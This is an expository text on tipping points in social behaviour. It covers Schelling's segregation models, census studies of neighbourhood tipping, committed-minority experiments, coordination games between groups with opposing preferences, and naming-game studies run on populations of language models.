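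Some mixtures satisfy everyone living in them. With 20 residents from each group, the black residents would accept up to 24 white neighbours and the white residents up to 32 black ones. But people outside would be content there too, so they move in. Once there are more than 25 white residents, some black residents will be discontented, however many there are. The least tolerant black residents leave, which worsens the ratio for the others, and the process continues until no black residents remain. If black people arrive much faster than white people, the white residents can be the ones to leave. The only stable outcomes are an all-white area and an all-black one.

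A stable mixture is possible if people are more tolerant and the groups are equal in size. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, the most tolerant accept a ratio of five to one, and the median person accepts two and a half to one. The formula becomes 5W × (1 − W/100), and the area can settle at 80 residents from each group. If an 81st white person moves in, the white residents will accept only 77 black neighbours, so a white resident leaves. If there are 79 white residents, they will accept almost 83 black neighbours, so another white person moves in.

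All-white and all-black areas are still stable under these schedules. A black household that moved alone into a white area would soon leave, but about 28 people who moved in together would all be content to stay. They need to know that others will come, as the hunters do in the stag hunt.

Greater tolerance does not always make a mixed neighbourhood more stable. If the second example has 100 white people but only 50 black people, the stable mixture disappears, because white people keep entering until they outnumber the black residents by more than those residents will accept. If only the 40 most tolerant white people may enter, the area can settle at 40 residents from each group. It can also settle there if the other 60 white people become so intolerant that they won't live with any black neighbours, because they then stay out and the white population remains small.

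The schedules also fit people who like mixed neighbourhoods but do not want to be too small a minority. Schelling had built the model for people who would rather live apart, and he was surprised that it gave the same results for people who like mixing. A segregated area is therefore poor evidence that its residents wanted segregation, much as a full riot is poor evidence that the crowd was radical.

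### Demands that add up to more than one

Inside a fixed boundary, the black and white shares of the population must add up to 100 per cent. If all the white people want to be at least three quarters of the residents and all the black people want to be at least one third, no mixture can satisfy both groups, because their demands add up to 108 per cent. If white people instead want to be at least two thirds and black people at least one fifth, any mixture between 20 and 33 per cent black satisfies both groups. When limits vary within each group, a mixture can satisfy its residents only if at least some white people and some black people have compatible demands.

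Schelling's model, usually cited for tipping, also contains disagreement between subgroups. If the minimum shares that the two groups demand for themselves are compatible, an area may remain all white because nobody wants to be the first black resident, and a group that moves in together can change that. If those shares add up to more than 100 per cent, the two groups want different neighbourhoods. Moving together may then replace one group with the other, but it can't create a lasting mixture. A census would give the same figures in both cases.

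The constraint is looser without a fixed boundary, since everyone can then be in the majority in their own immediate surroundings. Schelling explored this in his better-known checkerboard model, where counters represent people and each person's neighbourhood is the eight surrounding squares. In one run, he placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board, leaving some squares empty. The rule was that at least half of a counter's neighbours had to be of its own kind. Schelling moved counters that didn't meet this rule to the nearest empty square where they would, until all of them met it. The average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four fifths. When the rule required only about a third, the final board was much less segregated.

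### Do real neighbourhoods tip?

American writers on housing used the idea of a tipping point before Schelling modelled it, and commonly put it at about 20 per cent black in some eastern cities. Schelling described one well-documented case, Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where black families bought a few homes in 1955. The third sale convinced everyone that the neighbourhood would become mixed. A year later there had been 40 sales, and after another two years more than half the residents were black. People were partly responding to what they expected to happen. By the time the neighbourhood was 40 per cent black, nearly everyone assumed that all the white residents would eventually leave.

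The tipping point can be far from a typical resident's limit. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, gives an example in which white residents' limits follow a bell curve and the median person is content in a 75 per cent white neighbourhood. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the neighbourhood tips at 86 per cent white. Slightly below that level, the least tolerant residents leave, then the next least tolerant, until the white share falls to zero. Slightly above it, the white share rises to about 99 per cent.

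Easterly tested this prediction with census data on American metropolitan neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000, treating each census tract of about 4,000 residents as a neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods tip, the white share should fall in tracts that start below the tipping point and hold steady or rise in those that start above it. Easterly fitted a flexible curve relating the change in a tract's white share to its initial level, first assuming the same tipping point everywhere and then letting it vary with other neighbourhood characteristics. White flight was greater from tracts that had been very white than from mixed ones, roughly the reverse of the prediction. Even so, the white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in nearly 10 per cent of tracts over the thirty years.

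A year earlier, *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, by the economists Card, Mas and Rothstein, had reached a very different conclusion from the same data source. They defined minorities as everyone except non-Hispanic white people and let each metropolitan area have its own tipping point. In their version of the model, a neighbourhood can stay mixed for some time as demand from minority households grows and the minority share gradually rises. At a critical share, the mix stops being stable and the remaining white households leave.

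They studied between 104 and 114 metropolitan areas in each of three decades. In each area, they used a random two thirds of the tracts to find the minority share at which the white population grew at the area's average rate, and took this as the candidate tipping point. They then used the remaining third to measure how much white population growth dropped at that point. Using different tracts for the two steps mattered because searching data for the largest drop will usually find one, even if only by chance.

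The average tipping point was a minority share of 12 per cent in the 1970s and 14 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, but it varied considerably between cities. The ten-year change in a tract's white population, measured as a share of the tract's initial population, was on average 12 percentage points lower just above the tipping point than just below it in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes, as the model predicts. Card and colleagues also counted a steep slope near the critical share as tipping, since small differences between neighbourhoods would blur a true jump.

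A difference of 12 per cent over a decade is much smaller than the loss of every white household. Minority households also did not fully replace the missing white ones, as they would if the number of homes were fixed. Total population growth was lower in tracts just above the tipping point, by 10 per cent of the initial population in the 1970s and 15 per cent in the 1980s. In a follow-up paper, Card and the same co-authors found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point were attracting both white and minority residents, so they were not becoming all white as they would in Schelling's two-way version.

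Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) reanalysed Card and colleagues' data in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* to find where in each city the drops occurred. They separated thinly populated suburban tracts from urban ones, and divided the urban tracts by whether they were close to an existing cluster of mostly minority tracts. The table shows the change in white population growth at the tipping point, as a percentage of the tract's initial population.

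| | All tracts | Urban, near a minority cluster | Urban, farther away | Suburban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| **1980s** | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| **1990s** | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |

In the 1970s and 1980s, the largest drops were in the suburbs, where few white residents were leaving. During the 1970s, the white share fell by more than 25 percentage points in only about 4 per cent of suburban tracts, compared with 25 per cent of urban tracts near minority clusters. White households were moving into new suburbs in large numbers and favoured those with the fewest minority residents. This made growth much faster on the side of the supposed tipping point with fewer minority residents, which could happen without white residents leaving the other side. When Davis and colleagues looked at the white share of each suburban tract instead of the number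 of white residents, the drop at the tipping point was less than 1 percentage point in both decades.

The urban tracts farther from minority clusters provide the clearest test of the bounded-neighbourhood model, in which residents care only about the mix inside their own boundary. The drops there were statistically indistinguishable from zero in the first two decades and small in the third. Nearer the clusters, the drops were modest but distinguishable from zero, averaging about 5 per cent. A stricter statistical method for detecting jumps, applied to all the tracts together, found no drops distinguishable from zero.

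These results give good reason to doubt that sharp tipping at a fixed percentage explains much of the racial change in American cities. They fit better with the idea that people respond to the areas around them, as in the checkerboard model. More than half of the tracts whose white share fell by over 25 percentage points in the 1970s lay on the boundary between a mostly white cluster and a mostly minority one. The proportion rose to about 80 per cent when Davis and colleagues included tracts connected to the boundary by an unbroken chain of tracts that had changed as much.

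They acknowledge that this evidence is not causal, since housing discrimination and sorting by income could also concentrate change along boundaries. They also show that a small rise in minority demand can transform a neighbourhood that has only one equilibrium at a time, if white demand is sensitive enough to the minority share. A drastic change therefore does not prove that the neighbourhood had two stable states.

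Ten-year census intervals are also too long to show a cascade directly. Russell Woods went from a handful of black families to a black majority in about three years, so the census might have recorded the neighbourhood only before and after the change. To tell whether each departure prompted the next, researchers would need to know when households moved and the racial makeup of their neighbourhoods at the time.

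## How large a committed minority must be to change a convention

Several experiments test whether a committed minority, meaning people who keep to one choice whatever the others do, can overturn a convention. Unlike the census, these experiments let researchers record every choice in order and set the size of the minority. Theory predicts that the convention will hold until the minority reaches a critical size and then give way.

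Early simulations of how people settle on shared words suggested that a committed minority of 10 per cent could change a group's convention, while qualitative studies of women in corporate leadership suggested 30 or even 40 per cent. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested such estimates by varying the size of the minority in otherwise similar groups that played a game about naming a face.

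### The name-matching game

In each round, a computer pairs the members of a group at random and shows everyone the same picture. Each player types a name for the person in it without seeing the partner's answer. Both players gain 10 cents if the names match and lose 10 cents if they don't. Each then sees what the other typed. Players don't know who their partners are or how many people are in the group. Nobody earns anything for group-wide agreement, but the group soon settles on one name.

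In the model behind the experiment, players remember the names their last M partners used and choose the most common one. This is the best reply if those partners are a fair sample of the group. Suppose everyone says Emma, and then a quarter of the group commits to saying Mary. A player who remembers 12 partners will switch after hearing Mary from at least seven. The chance that seven or more of 12 random partners belong to the minority is only 1.4 per cent. But the few players who switch then say Mary to their own partners, which makes others a little more likely to switch.

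A short calculation shows where this process ends. Let C be the committed share of the group, q the share of all answers that are Mary, and G(q) the probability that Mary is the most common name in a player's memory, with a tie counting as half. The group settles where:

q = C + (1 − C) × G(q)

This has the same form as the threshold recursion for a population in which some people always act. If C is 20 per cent, q settles at about 21 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of the uncommitted players are saying Mary at any time. If C is 30 per cent and everyone's memory refills at each step, q rises from 30 per cent to 35, 41, 49 and then 63 per cent, and Mary soon takes over. With a memory of 12, Mary takes over if C is above 24.2 per cent, the figure Centola and colleagues found by simulation.

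The critical size of the minority rises with the number of past partners that players remember, from just over 10 per cent of the group when they remember four to about 40 per cent when they remember 100. This is because a player who remembers fewer partners is more likely, by chance, to remember mostly committed ones. When a quarter of the group is committed, there is a 5 per cent chance that at least three of a player's last four partners belong to the minority, but almost no chance that most of the last 100 do.

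Payoffs also affect the critical size, because a player may prefer a name that matches less often if a match on it is worth more. If 60 per cent of remembered partners said Emma and a match on Emma is worth 1, saying Emma is worth 0.6 on average. If the other 40 per cent said Mary and a match on Mary is worth 2, saying Mary is worth 0.8, so the player switches to Mary. The critical size then falls below 10 per cent. If the old name is instead worth twice as much as the new one, the equation gives a critical size of a little over 40 per cent. Centola and colleagues describe the effect of a preference for the old name as marginal, which can be true only if the preference is mild.

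### Ten groups and the 25 per cent figure

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and ran the game in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates working for the researchers all began entering a different one. The researchers chose a new name that had often become a convention in earlier experiments, so that it would be a plausible alternative. They ran the groups in pairs of equal size, with confederates making up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other.

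The five smaller minorities, the largest of which made up 21 per cent of its group, all failed. By the final round, an average of 6 per cent of the other players in these groups were using the new name. The five larger minorities, which made up between 25 and 31 per cent of their groups, all won over more than half of the other players. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more member than the unsuccessful one.

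The 25 per cent figure comes partly from these results and partly from the model. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show where in that gap the change occurred. The model predicts a critical size of about 24 per cent in a large population. The researchers estimated people's memory length from earlier experiments on the same website, rather than choosing the value that fitted best. The model also correctly predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices. But for groups this small, playing about 45 rounds, the model gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent for the critical size. The experiment also had only ten groups. Even if minorities of 25 to 31 per cent succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, there would be a one in twenty chance of five successes out of five.

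The uncommitted players earned 10 cents for matching, whether on Mary or Emma, so they had no reason to resist the new name once enough partners were using it. The game therefore tests critical mass without disagreement between subgroups. It can't show how large a minority must be when the majority prefers the existing convention and would lose something by giving it up.

### When the first to change pay the most

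Real norms often persist because people punish those who break them. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a new option but had to pay a penalty for adopting it early. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, round by round, the payoffs of more and more randomly chosen students changed permanently to favor green, until nearly everyone preferred it. The students knew this would happen, so they had little reason to think they alone wanted green.

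Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was higher the more people in the group were choosing the other colour. Let p be the maximum penalty, b the extra amount a person earns from the preferred colour, and q the share of the group choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green can expect to lose p(1 − q)², because both the chance of a mismatch and the size of the penalty depend on how many people choose blue. Someone who chooses blue can expect to lose pq². A person who prefers green therefore gains by choosing it once q is above:

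0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

The tipping point was 43 per cent in the baseline groups, where the benefit was about a seventh of the penalty. It fell to 30 per cent when the researchers raised the benefit to two fifths of the penalty.

Some people will switch before then because they hope to bring the change forward. A person who expects to speed it up by γ rounds has a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p. To be willing to go first, someone in a baseline group would have to expect to speed it up by more than six rounds, whereas one and a half rounds would be enough with the higher benefit. Given the spread of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data, about one person in 100 would go first in the baseline groups, compared with more than half of those with the higher benefit.

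The researchers ran six groups in each of nine versions of the experiment:

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 43 per cent | 0 of 6 |
| **Higher benefit** | 30 per cent | 6 of 6 |
| **Lower penalty** | 23 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| **Members set the penalty** | 40 per cent on average | 1 of 6 |
| **Opinion poll** | 43 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| **Information about preferences** | 43 per cent | 4 of 6 |
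| **Smaller groups** | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| **Reward for early movers** | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| **Faster feedback** | 43 per cent | 1 of 6 |

Their threshold model predicted that groups would almost always change if the tipping point was below 35 per cent and would rarely change if it was much higher. This was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. The 35 per cent limit describes how favourable the payoffs must be for enough people to start choosing green on their own. It is not an alternative to Centola's 25 per cent, since nobody in these groups was committed in advance.

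Nearly everyone in the baseline groups eventually preferred green, so these groups were stuck because members were waiting for one another, as in the stag hunt. In the version where members set the penalty, groups could have made change easier, but they set the penalty too high. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same researchers, explains that people who still preferred blue chose high penalties at first. People who preferred green then did the same, to avoid the losses from each attempt to change.

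The opinion poll took place in round 14, when most people were likely to prefer green. Everyone already knew that preferences were shifting, so the poll probably helped mainly by giving people an occasion to switch together, like the public incidents that Schelling believed potential rioters needed. Faster feedback about other people's choices led to fewer attempts at change, perhaps because the first people to switch quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue.

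People who switched early tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups that changed. Rewarding early movers produced a cluster of them in each of the six groups, but three of the groups still failed to change. Andreoni and colleagues point out that the reward did not motivate people who were slightly more reluctant, who are also needed for a cascade. Granovetter's crowd likewise stopped at one rioter when nobody had a threshold of 1.

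### Why there is no universal percentage

Some campaigners have taken 25 per cent as a target for social change in general. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an essay by Özden, quotes one who hopes to widen the circle of people committed to "systemic change" to roughly a quarter of the population. Özden disputes that the name-matching experiment supports this target. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a page of notes on the argument with the same title as the paper, lists two of Özden's reasons. Players in the game earn money by adopting a popular new name, whereas people who change their behaviour for a social cause are often worse off for it. Real norms also form not only in anonymous pairs, like those in the game, but in families, among friends and on social media, where people deal with many others at once.

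These are good reasons not to apply the figure to something like eating less meat, and Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not universal. They note that people can be emotionally attached to an established behaviour, which would make them less willing to switch than players who care only about matching. The first objection would not apply to every social change, though, since some changes become cheaper or more rewarding as they spread.

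A wider review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), also found an average of about 25 per cent. It compared simulations, experiments and historical data in which a new behaviour spread from a minority to a majority. Its figure is the share of people who had adopted the behaviour when adoption was accelerating fastest. That share includes converts as well as committed people, so it can be much larger than the minority that started the change. The range was 10 to 43 per cent, and only 36 per cent of the real-world and experimental cases tipped at or below 25 per cent. Everall and colleagues concluded that "a universal critical mass is not guaranteed". The data also included the experiments by Centola and Andreoni, so the average is not independent support for either.

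The critical size also depends on how long the minority has. In the name-matching model, even a small committed minority would eventually win by chance, because its members never change their minds and everyone else can, though the wait may be too long to matter in practice. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed people who also move around a network by swapping places with their neighbours, which exposes new people to them. In most of the settings tested, the minority won if the simulation ran for long enough, and movement shortened the wait the most. A minority that looks too small after a month might therefore be large enough after ten years, provided its members stay committed.

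### Populations of language models

Researchers have also run the name-matching game with language models, the programs behind chatbots, instead of people. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, each population usually had 24 agents, all copies of one model. Each agent received a written record of its last five encounters and chose a letter as its "name". Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, whichever letters they chose.

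Although the letters were worth the same, populations tended to settle on particular ones. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but they developed a preference after a couple of encounters. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this added up until the whole population was using M.

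The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on whether the minority promoted the letter that the population already favoured. Across the four models tested, the size needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population to a 67 per cent majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. This leaning works much like the unequal payoffs in Centola's model, where a minority needed far fewer members if its name was worth more to everyone. These populations also had no subgroup disagreement, since all the agents in each one shared the same leaning.

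Larger populations of LLM agents settle more reliably on the word they favour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations of different sizes. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and all runs with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The study did not test committed minorities, but it suggests that a small minority might change the convention in a small population that had settled on the less favoured word by chance. A large population will usually have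 settled on the favoured word already, which is harder to dislodge.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents using the same recorded probabilities, but let agents interact only with their contacts in a network. The critical share was the smallest committed minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical share across the word pairs, in per cent, with committed agents placed at random. It leaves out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents.

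| Model | Favoured word, everyone can meet | Favoured word, four contacts each | Less favoured word, everyone can meet | Less favoured word, four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 23.7 | 30.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 16.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| **QwQ-32B** | 43.5 | 42.2 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| **Phi-4** | 28.8 | 12.8 | 26.2 | 10.2 |

In every row, the established convention was harder to overturn when it was the favoured word. Populations were usually easier to tip when each member had only four contacts, but Llama 3.1 populations using their favoured word became harder to tip.

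The critical share also depended on how well connected the committed agents were. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median critical share was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they were the least connected. Everall and colleagues, however, advise campaigners not to rely on very well-connected people, partly because such people hear from so many others that they are hard to win over. Passaro and colleagues avoided that difficulty by making the well-connected agents committed from the start.

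## Two groups that prefer different conventions

The populations in the name-matching games had no subgroups with opposing preferences, but many real populations have them. For example, everyone in a bilingual town wants to be understood, but each community would rather be understood in its own language. In *Competing conventions*, Neary (2012) modelled such a population with a coordination game called the Language Game.

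### Deriving thresholds from preferences

The population consists of two groups, A and B. Everyone meets everyone else, and each person picks one option, a or b, to use in all of these meetings. Two people who pick different options get nothing from their meeting. Two people who match get a payoff that depends on their group and on the option:

| | Match on a | Match on b |
|---|---|---|
| **A member gets** | p | 1 − p |
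| **B member gets** | 1 − q | q |

Both p and q lie between one half and one, so A members prefer to match on a and B members prefer to match on b. Each person's overall payoff is the average across all their meetings.

Suppose a share x of the other people choose a. An A member then gets px on average by choosing a and (1 − p)(1 − x) by choosing b. Choosing a is better if:

px > (1 − p)(1 − x), which simplifies to x > 1 − p

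For a B member, choosing a is better if:

(1 − q)x > q(1 − x), which simplifies to x > q

The threshold for choosing a is therefore 1 − p for every A member, which is below one half, and q for every B member, which is above one half. A stronger preference moves a group's threshold further from one half.

Subgroup disagreement over two options is therefore a threshold distribution with two spikes. Its running total, F, is zero up to 1 − p, equals group A's share of the population between 1 − p and q, and is one above q. Granovetter's recursion applies to it as to any other distribution. But we can't tell from the thresholds which option people prefer, as with the two workers who shared a strike threshold of 30. A member of B with q = 0.75 needs the same odds to choose a as Skyrms's stag hunter needs to hunt stag but, unlike the hunter, would be unhappy if everyone chose a.

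### A population of sixty and forty

In a population of 60 A members and 40 B members, with p = q = 0.7, an A member will choose a if at least 30 others do, and a B member will if at least 70 others do. The three stable states have 0, 60 or 100 per cent of the population choosing a. These are also the stable points where F meets the 45-degree line in Granovetter's graph.

| | A member's average payoff | B member's average payoff |
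|---|---|---|
| **Everyone chooses b** | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Split: A members choose a, B members choose b** | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| **Everyone chooses a** | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose everyone starts with b and 30 A members commit to a. That is enough to make the other 30 A members switch, which brings the number choosing a to 60. The B members switch only once they see 70 people choosing a, so the spread stops there. If 10 B members also commit to a, the total reaches 70 and the remaining B members follow.

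With those ten B members committed, only 20 A members need to commit. These 30 people win over the other 40 A members, which brings the total to 70, and the remaining B members then join. Thirty committed people can produce either a split or a complete change, depending on which groups they come from.

In the split, B members each get 0.28 by keeping to the option they prefer, but they would get 0.30 if everyone chose a. None of them will switch alone, because a B member who did would match only the 60 A members and get 0.18. So in this example the B members are also waiting for one another, even though the split arose from a disagreement. The A members have no such reason to give way, since they get more in the split than they would if everyone chose b.

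This overlap disappears if group B is larger or cares more. Once B members make up more than about 43 per cent of the population, with p and q still at 0.7, they prefer the split to everyone choosing a. Each group would then lose by switching to the other's convention, and reassuring people that others will switch with them would not help.

### When the split fails

The split is stable only if group A's share of the population lies between the thresholds 1 − p and q. At or below 1 − p, too few people choose a for the A members to keep choosing it. At or above q, the A members alone are enough to make the B members switch.

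In the example, the split fails if q is below about 0.6. With q = 0.55, a B member switches to a once 55 people choose it, and there are 60 A members. The cascade started by the 30 committed A members, which previously stopped at a split, would now spread through the whole population. The B members would still prefer b, but too weakly to keep choosing it.

The split also fails if q stays at 0.7 and group A grows beyond about 70 per cent of the population, because B members would then have too few other B members to match with for b to be worth choosing. If group A shrinks below 30 per cent, its members switch to b instead.

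A group that makes up more than half of the population always has enough members to sustain its own choice, because its threshold is below one half. Neary found that the split is therefore stable only if the smaller group's preference is strong enough. When it is, every member of one group can adopt a new convention while nobody in the other does.

### Which outcomes last

Like Skyrms, Neary asked which state a population would be in most of the time if people occasionally made mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, a population usually spends nearly all its time in one state. We can find that state by counting how many people would have to make a mistake at about the same time to move the population from each stable state to another.

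Suppose everyone in the population of 60 A members and 40 B members reconsiders in every round. If everyone is choosing b, about 30 mistakes will lead the A members to switch to a, and ten more, by B members, will lead everyone to a. If everyone is choosing a, it takes about 30 mistakes to reach the split, where each group chooses its own preferred option, and about 30 more, by A members, to lead everyone to b. Because fewer mistakes are needed to reach a, the population spends most of its time with everyone choosing a, the larger group's preferred option.

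If p and q rise to 0.9, ten mistakes are enough to move the population from either uniform state to the split, but leaving the split takes at least 30. Two groups with strong preferences will therefore stay split, even though either group could adapt to the other.

Neary showed that in every outcome that lasts, everyone within a given group chooses the same option. Which outcome lasts depends on the groups' relative sizes, the strength of their preferences and how quickly their members adapt. Becoming larger or quicker to adapt, relative to the other group, never makes a group worse off in the long run.

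Which group reconsiders first can determine which convention the population settles on. Suppose everyone in the population of 60 A members and 40 B members is choosing b, again with p = q = 0.7, when 20 A members and 15 B members switch to a by mistake. If the A members reconsider first, all 60 choose a, since 35 people are already choosing it. Together with the 15 B members they make 75, so the rest of group B switches to a as well. If the B members reconsider first, the 15 go back to b. That leaves only 20 people choosing a, so they go back to b too.

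These results assume that everyone meets everyone, but a split is easier to sustain when people mostly meet members of their own group. In *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, Neary and Newton (2017) identified a class of networks in which people who prefer different options will nearly always end up behaving differently if the network is large enough, however weak their preferences are. A lasting split in such a network is therefore not evidence of strong preferences.

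### Learning whom one is dealing with

Members of a linguistic minority often speak one language at home and another at work. Nobody can do this in Neary's game, because each person has to use the same option with everyone. In *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, Rozzi (2021) changed the game so that people can give up some of their payoff to learn which group the other person belongs to, and then choose their option based on that.

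If learning is free, the game separates into three: meetings within A, meetings within B, and meetings between the groups. Each can settle on a or b, so there are eight stable states instead of three. In the long run, each group uses its preferred option internally, and when the groups meet, both use the option preferred by the group that cares more or is sufficiently larger.

The result is much the same when learning whom you are meeting takes a little effort, except that only one group makes that effort. Members of the group whose option prevails can use it with everyone, so they don't need to know whom they are meeting, while members of the other group have to find out each time.

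Suppose the population of 60 and 40 is split. A member of group B who can recognise A members and choose a with them gains about 0.18 per meeting on average. If learning to do this lowers the payoff by less than that, B members will start learning and the split will break down. Once all of them have learned, an A member gets the full 0.70, while a B member gets about 0.46 minus the loss from learning. Both groups are then better off than they were in the split, but only group B has adjusted.

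If learning others' preferences takes too much effort, nobody does it, and the possible outcomes are the three in Neary's game. In Rozzi's model, therefore, the two groups can keep failing to match only if people find it hard to tell who prefers what and the groups either have strong preferences or are close enough in size.

### Two hundred rounds in the laboratory

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology play the Language Game. Each of the 12 sessions had 20 players and lasted 200 rounds. After each round, players saw how many people had chosen each option, but not which group those people belonged to. They couldn't communicate, and the options were labelled "#" and "&" so that the labels would not steer either group towards the option it preferred.

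The game had three versions, with four sessions of each. The split was stable in all three. Each pair of payoffs below lists an A member's payoff per round, then a B member's, multiplied by 100.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group sizes** | 11 A, 9 B | 12 A, 8 B | 15 A, 5 B |
| **Everyone chooses a** | 57, 33 | 58, 29 | 58, 20 |
| **Split** | 30, 28 | 34, 26 | 43, 17 |
| **Everyone chooses b** | 43, 67 | 42, 71 | 42, 80 |
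| **Where populations converged** | b | a | a |

In all four sessions of Game 1, the first round was within four players of an exact split. If everyone had then always chosen the best reply to the previous round, the populations would have stayed split. More than 92 per cent of all choices were best replies, but the rest were enough to move every population out of more than one stable state. Populations moved from the range of one stable state to that of another between 5 and 27 times per session.

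Many of the departures from best replies appear to have been deliberate. Players who had just departed from the best reply did so again about half the time, and other players did so 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Departures were also more common in the group that was losing out. In Game 1, when a was the best reply for everyone, B members still chose b 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for A members. In exit surveys, some players said they had been signalling their unhappiness with the current outcome. They were trying to act as a committed minority, at least for a few rounds.

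Players also left the split, where each group was choosing its favourite, even though this meant giving way to the other group. The payoffs suggest why some were willing to. In every game, both groups would have earned more than in the split if everyone had chosen a. In Game 1, both would also have earned more if everyone had chosen b, and the A members stood to gain 13 points by giving way, compared with 5 for the B members. The A members eventually gave way in that game.

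The split was also very close to tipping. In Games 1 and 2, once two B members switched to a, the other B members did best to follow. In Game 3, one switch was enough. About 8 per cent of choices were departures, so a population of 20 would average one or two per round. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people leave a split when it is fragile and unrewarding. It does not show how long a split would last between larger groups with stronger preferences, such as the population with p and q at 0.9.

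The final states match the prediction of the simplest theory, in which everyone is equally likely to make a mistake. That theory predicts b in the long run for Game 1 and a for Games 2 and 3. If people departed from best replies only in the direction of their own group's favourite, all three games should have ended at b. The match is odd because people were clearly not all equally likely to depart from best replies. I would not read much into it, since there were four sessions of each game and the theory is about what happens over an unlimited time.

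### Paid only for unanimity

Players in the Language Game still earn something when the group splits. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) studied a harsher case in which nobody earned anything unless everyone agreed. They placed 36 University of Pennsylvania students in a network and gave them one minute to all choose red or all choose blue. The students could change colour as often as they liked, but could see only their immediate neighbours' current choices.

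Some students earned more if everyone chose red, and others earned more if everyone chose blue. With weak preferences, a student earned $1.25 if everyone chose the colour that paid them more and $0.75 if everyone chose the other. With strong preferences, these payments were $1.50 and $0.50. The software scrambled the colours, so one student's red might be another's blue. Otherwise the group could have settled on always choosing red, which would have made the rest of the session trivial.

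The students played 81 games and reached agreement in 55, taking 44 seconds on average. How often they succeeded depended on how the network connected people with different preferences:

| | Games that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| **Two groups of 18, with most links inside the groups or an even balance** | 17 of 36 |
| **Two groups of 18, with most links between the groups** | 14 of 18 |
| **A well-connected minority that preferred the other colour** | 24 of 27 |

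In the last set of games, the researchers gave the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most links a preference for one colour and everyone else a preference for the other. The minority's colour won all 24 games that reached agreement. In these games, students usually moved quickly toward the majority's colour at first, then switched as the well-connected students influenced their neighbours.

A minority of six out of 36 can look like a majority to the people around it. Kearns and colleagues simulated players who choose each colour with a probability proportional to its payment multiplied by the share of neighbours choosing it. Suppose a player prefers blue but has three neighbours, two of whom belong to the minority and are choosing red. If the payments are $0.75 for red and $1.25 for blue, the player chooses red about 55 per cent of the time. With payments of $0.50 and $1.50, the figure falls to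 40 per cent. The rule reproduced fairly well which games took a long time, with a correlation of 0.60 between the simulated and actual times to agreement.

The well-connected members favoured the minority's colour from the start, so, as in Passaro and colleagues' simulations, nobody had to win them over. But they would also rather have agreed on the other colour than earned nothing, so they were not committed in the strict sense, and their success doesn't give a critical size for a committed minority. It does show that a majority who prefer one option may be unable to establish it.

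Strong preferences on both sides made agreement less likely. The students agreed in 14 of 27 games when both groups had strong preferences and in 19 of 27 when both had weak ones. They agreed most often, in 22 of 27 games, when one group had a strong preference and the other a weak one. In 18 of those 22 games, they agreed on the colour favoured by the group with the stronger preference.

Games rarely failed because people refused to give way. Only five of the 26 failures were due to students who had defied all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds. Even the student who earned the most overall accepted the lower payment in 27 of the 55 successful games. Students who held out for their preferred colour early in a game tended to earn more, but they had to know when to give way. A failed game could look like deadlock between two stubborn groups even though most players were willing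 to compromise and had run out of time.

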